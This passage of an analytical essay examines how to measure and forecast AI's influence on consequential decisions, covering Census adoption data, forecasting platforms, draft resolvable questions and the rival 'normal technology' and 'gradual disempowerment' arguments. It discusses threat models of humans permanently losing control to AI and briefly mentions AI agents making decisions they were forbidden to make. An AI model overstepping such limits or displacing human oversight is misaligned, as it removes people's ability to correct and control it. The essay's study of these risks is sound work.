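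Measures tied to one product go out of date. Dinlersoz and colleagues recall that the Census Bureau once added a question on supermarket self-checkout, which looked certain to become universal. Some chains then abandoned it, and Amazon opened shops with no checkout. An indicator based on "chatbots" could become outdated in the same way, whereas one based on software that scores people or recommends decisions would outlast the current products. Questions that ask people to judge AI's effect also become less reliable over time. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that the longer a firm has used AI, the harder its managers find it to separate AI's effects from those of other changes they made. A survey asking officials what they would have decided without AI would probably become less reliable too, as fewer of them remember working without it.

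### Forecasting with a broken series

The Census series is only weakly linked to decisions, but it is useful for forecasting because the Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and forecasters can compare those expectations with what happened. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions were within two percentage points of the outcome on average, with large differences between industries.

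Two points is large relative to the share of firms using AI, which was only about 4% in late 2023. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of that year, firms expected the share to grow by more than 25% over six months, and it grew by 14%. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the paper by Highfill and Samuels behind these figures, describes a learning curve in which growth fell short of expectations at first, then exceeded them for a while, and has lately been close to them. Allen's Federal Reserve note gives an example from the later period. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were.

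The most recent expectations may have been too low again. Between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. By the start of November, the share using it had reached 25.0%, above that range, although by then the Bureau had renamed the technology "Super Intelligence" in the question. Firms in finance and professional services had already underestimated how much their AI use would grow in the first half of the year.

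The change of wording in November 2025 is a worse problem for forecasters than any of these errors. A question written in September 2025 on whether the Census figure would pass 15% by the end of the year would have resolved as yes, even though business use had hardly changed. The change also makes it hard to join the old and new series. Goldschlag reports that 4.6% of firms used AI at the start of 2024 under the old wording. The new wording raised the figure from about 10% to 17%. If it multiplied the figure by 1.7, the early 2024 figure would have been 7.8% under the new wording. If it added seven points, the early 2024 figure would have been 11.6%. The rise from then to November 2025 was either about nine points or about five. We can't tell which from the published national figures, so a trend fitted to the joined series would depend on which adjustment the forecaster chose.

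The series has less room to rise where AI use is already most common. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI last winter. Goldschlag notes that forecasters who want figures by state will also find about 28% of them missing, because the Bureau withholds those that might reveal confidential information.

### What forecasting panels and platforms ask now

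The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public. In the survey behind its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58.3% of the experts thought AI would make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% expected people to get worse. No measurement could settle the disagreement, because nobody tracks how good people are at difficult decisions. The question also concerns the quality of decisions rather than AI's influence on them, and AI could change half of all decisions and leave them no better on average.

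The panel has a more precise question about work. Experts predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market on the same question, gives a 38% chance to a figure between 5% and 10%, a 21% chance to one between 10% and 15%, and a 14% chance to one below 5%. The answer will come from a survey-based study by the St. Louis Fed or a similar one that a panel will choose. But because the question measures the share of hours, a judge who spends one minute reading an AI summary before a three-hour hearing adds almost nothing to the total, however much the summary affected the ruling.

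The institute's next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered harm caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, large economies becoming authoritarian, and governments restricting the release of a model. Questions listed in June 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were about AI's scores on intelligence tests, orders for Chinese chips, and whether an AI song would reach the Billboard chart. These questions are about what AI can do or how governments and companies will respond to it.

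One Metaculus question does concern handing a kind of decision to AI. Forecasters predict when AI will resolve yes-or-no questions on the site itself, a job that people now do. When 60 forecasters had answered, Metaculus (2023) put the chance at 70% by 2030 and 85% by 2035. Metaculus has an exact count of the questions it resolves, so it could also publish the share that AI resolves each year. Few of those decisions are consequential, but a hospital or benefits office could copy the format.

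An Elon University survey asked experts whether people would still be in control of technology-aided decisions by 2035. Like Gartner's narrower prediction about business decisions, the question has no baseline share and no agreed test, so experts who gave opposite answers could both claim in 2035 to have been right.

### Three questions that could be resolved

The following drafts each have a source, a date and a starting point.

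1. Will the Census Bureau report that at least 33% of US businesses used AI in any business function, in the last two-week period that ends before December 1, 2027? The figure was 25.0% at the start of November 2026, and 33% would roughly repeat the past year's growth. The question is void if the Bureau changes anything in the wording except the name of the technology.
2. Will eight social platforms together mark at least 40% of their statements of reasons for July to December 2027 as fully automated? The platforms are Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Pinterest, YouTube, Snapchat, LinkedIn and X, and the source is the daily files of the EU's transparency database as they stand on March 31, 2028. TikTok's automated decisions alone made up about 24% in the second half of 2025. Leave out any platform whose own share has jumped by more than 50 points from one month to the next.
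3. When researchers next publish a randomised trial that shows or hides a language model's recommendation in at least 1,000 real decisions on hiring, credit, benefits, bail or medical treatment, will the match rate be at least ten points higher when the recommendation is visible? Count only trials published between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 whose researchers registered the design in advance. The question is void if there are none.

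The first question measures adoption, so we would learn little about decisions from a yes. It is useful mainly because forecasters can practise on it and compare their forecasts with the firms' own expectations.

The second question is about delegation in one domain where most decisions have low stakes. Without its last condition, a platform as large as Pinterest could settle the question by changing a label.

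The third comes closest to measuring influence. Bail officials in Wisconsin and Utah matched a simple risk score about six points more often when they saw it, so ten points would suggest that language models sway professionals more than such scores do. The result would still give only the minimum share of decisions changed, and one trial might not be typical. The first trial may also be in medicine, where the stakes and habits differ from those in hiring. Forecasters could reduce this problem by answering separately for each domain.

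### Two rival expectations

Two well-known arguments about AI's future lead to different expectations for these indicators. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the first in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption and diffusion. The later stages take longer because people, organisations and laws have to adapt, and safety concerns slow them further in tasks where errors are dangerous. As evidence, they point to about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most use decades-old statistical techniques. They expect a growing part of human work to consist of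 controlling AI.

Rapid progress in what models can do doesn't refute this argument, which concerns how quickly institutions put new abilities to use.

The second argument, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to work, think and take part. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, competition pushes organisations to use it, and people lose both their direct control and the bargaining power that came from being needed. Losses in one area weaken people's ability to resist in the others. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and it may become impossible to reverse.

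Later papers describe how consequential decisions would pass to machines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that remove human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck. People then lose the expertise they would need to challenge the AI's decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes handovers that may each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions. It also distinguishes low human influence at one moment from a permanent loss of influence, which requires that people have no realistic way to restore it.

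Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Kulveit and colleagues forecast the indicators discussed here, so the table gives what their arguments imply.

| Indicator | AI as normal technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| General adoption | Rises | Rises |
| AI presence in high-stakes decisions | Rises slowly, well behind low-stakes work | Rises steadily as competitors delegate |
| High-stakes decisions with no human review | Stay rare | Become common |
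| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Steady or rising, as oversight becomes a larger part of the job | Falls as people lose practice |
| Performance of experienced staff when a tool is withdrawn | Good enough to carry on | Worsens year by year |
| Response to a serious failure | Organisations restrict or withdraw the tool | Withdrawal becomes impractical |

Adoption figures can't show which of the two arguments is right, because adoption would rise under both. The share of decisions that AI changes can't show this either, at least for some years. If that share is now 3% in some domain and grows by one percentage point a year, it will be 8% in 2031, which would fit a slow spread under human control or the early part of a steady loss of that control. The share of planted errors that people catch and the performance of staff without the tool are more useful indicators, because the direction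 each should move depends on which argument is right, and an organisation could start measuring both next year.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research that Kulveit and colleagues most want, including distinguishing helpful AI support from the displacement of human influence and finding the thresholds past which that influence is badly compromised. The paper suggests that statistical methods for long data series might detect disempowerment before the worst effects, but most of the available series are short or unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* found that signs of users acting on distorted beliefs or against their own values became more common in rated conversations with Claude up to November 2025, with a marked rise in distorted beliefs from June. But people choose which conversations to rate, so a change in who rates them could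 produce the same trend.

AI companies may provide the earliest test. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues regard the increase as a sign that important decisions are passing to AI. However, the figure measures work rather than decisions, and the same report acknowledges that people still set the overall direction and decide whether to launch or release a model. So far, work has moved to AI faster than authority has, which fits either argument.

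Pistillo and colleagues also propose that each AI company publish a list of decisions it will never hand to AI, along with every case in which an AI agent made one anyway. If these lists shrank year after year, that would be evidence for gradual disempowerment in the AI industry. It would be weaker evidence about hospitals and courts, because AI companies have unusually strong reasons to delegate decisions to AI and face few of the rules that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow its spread elsewhere.
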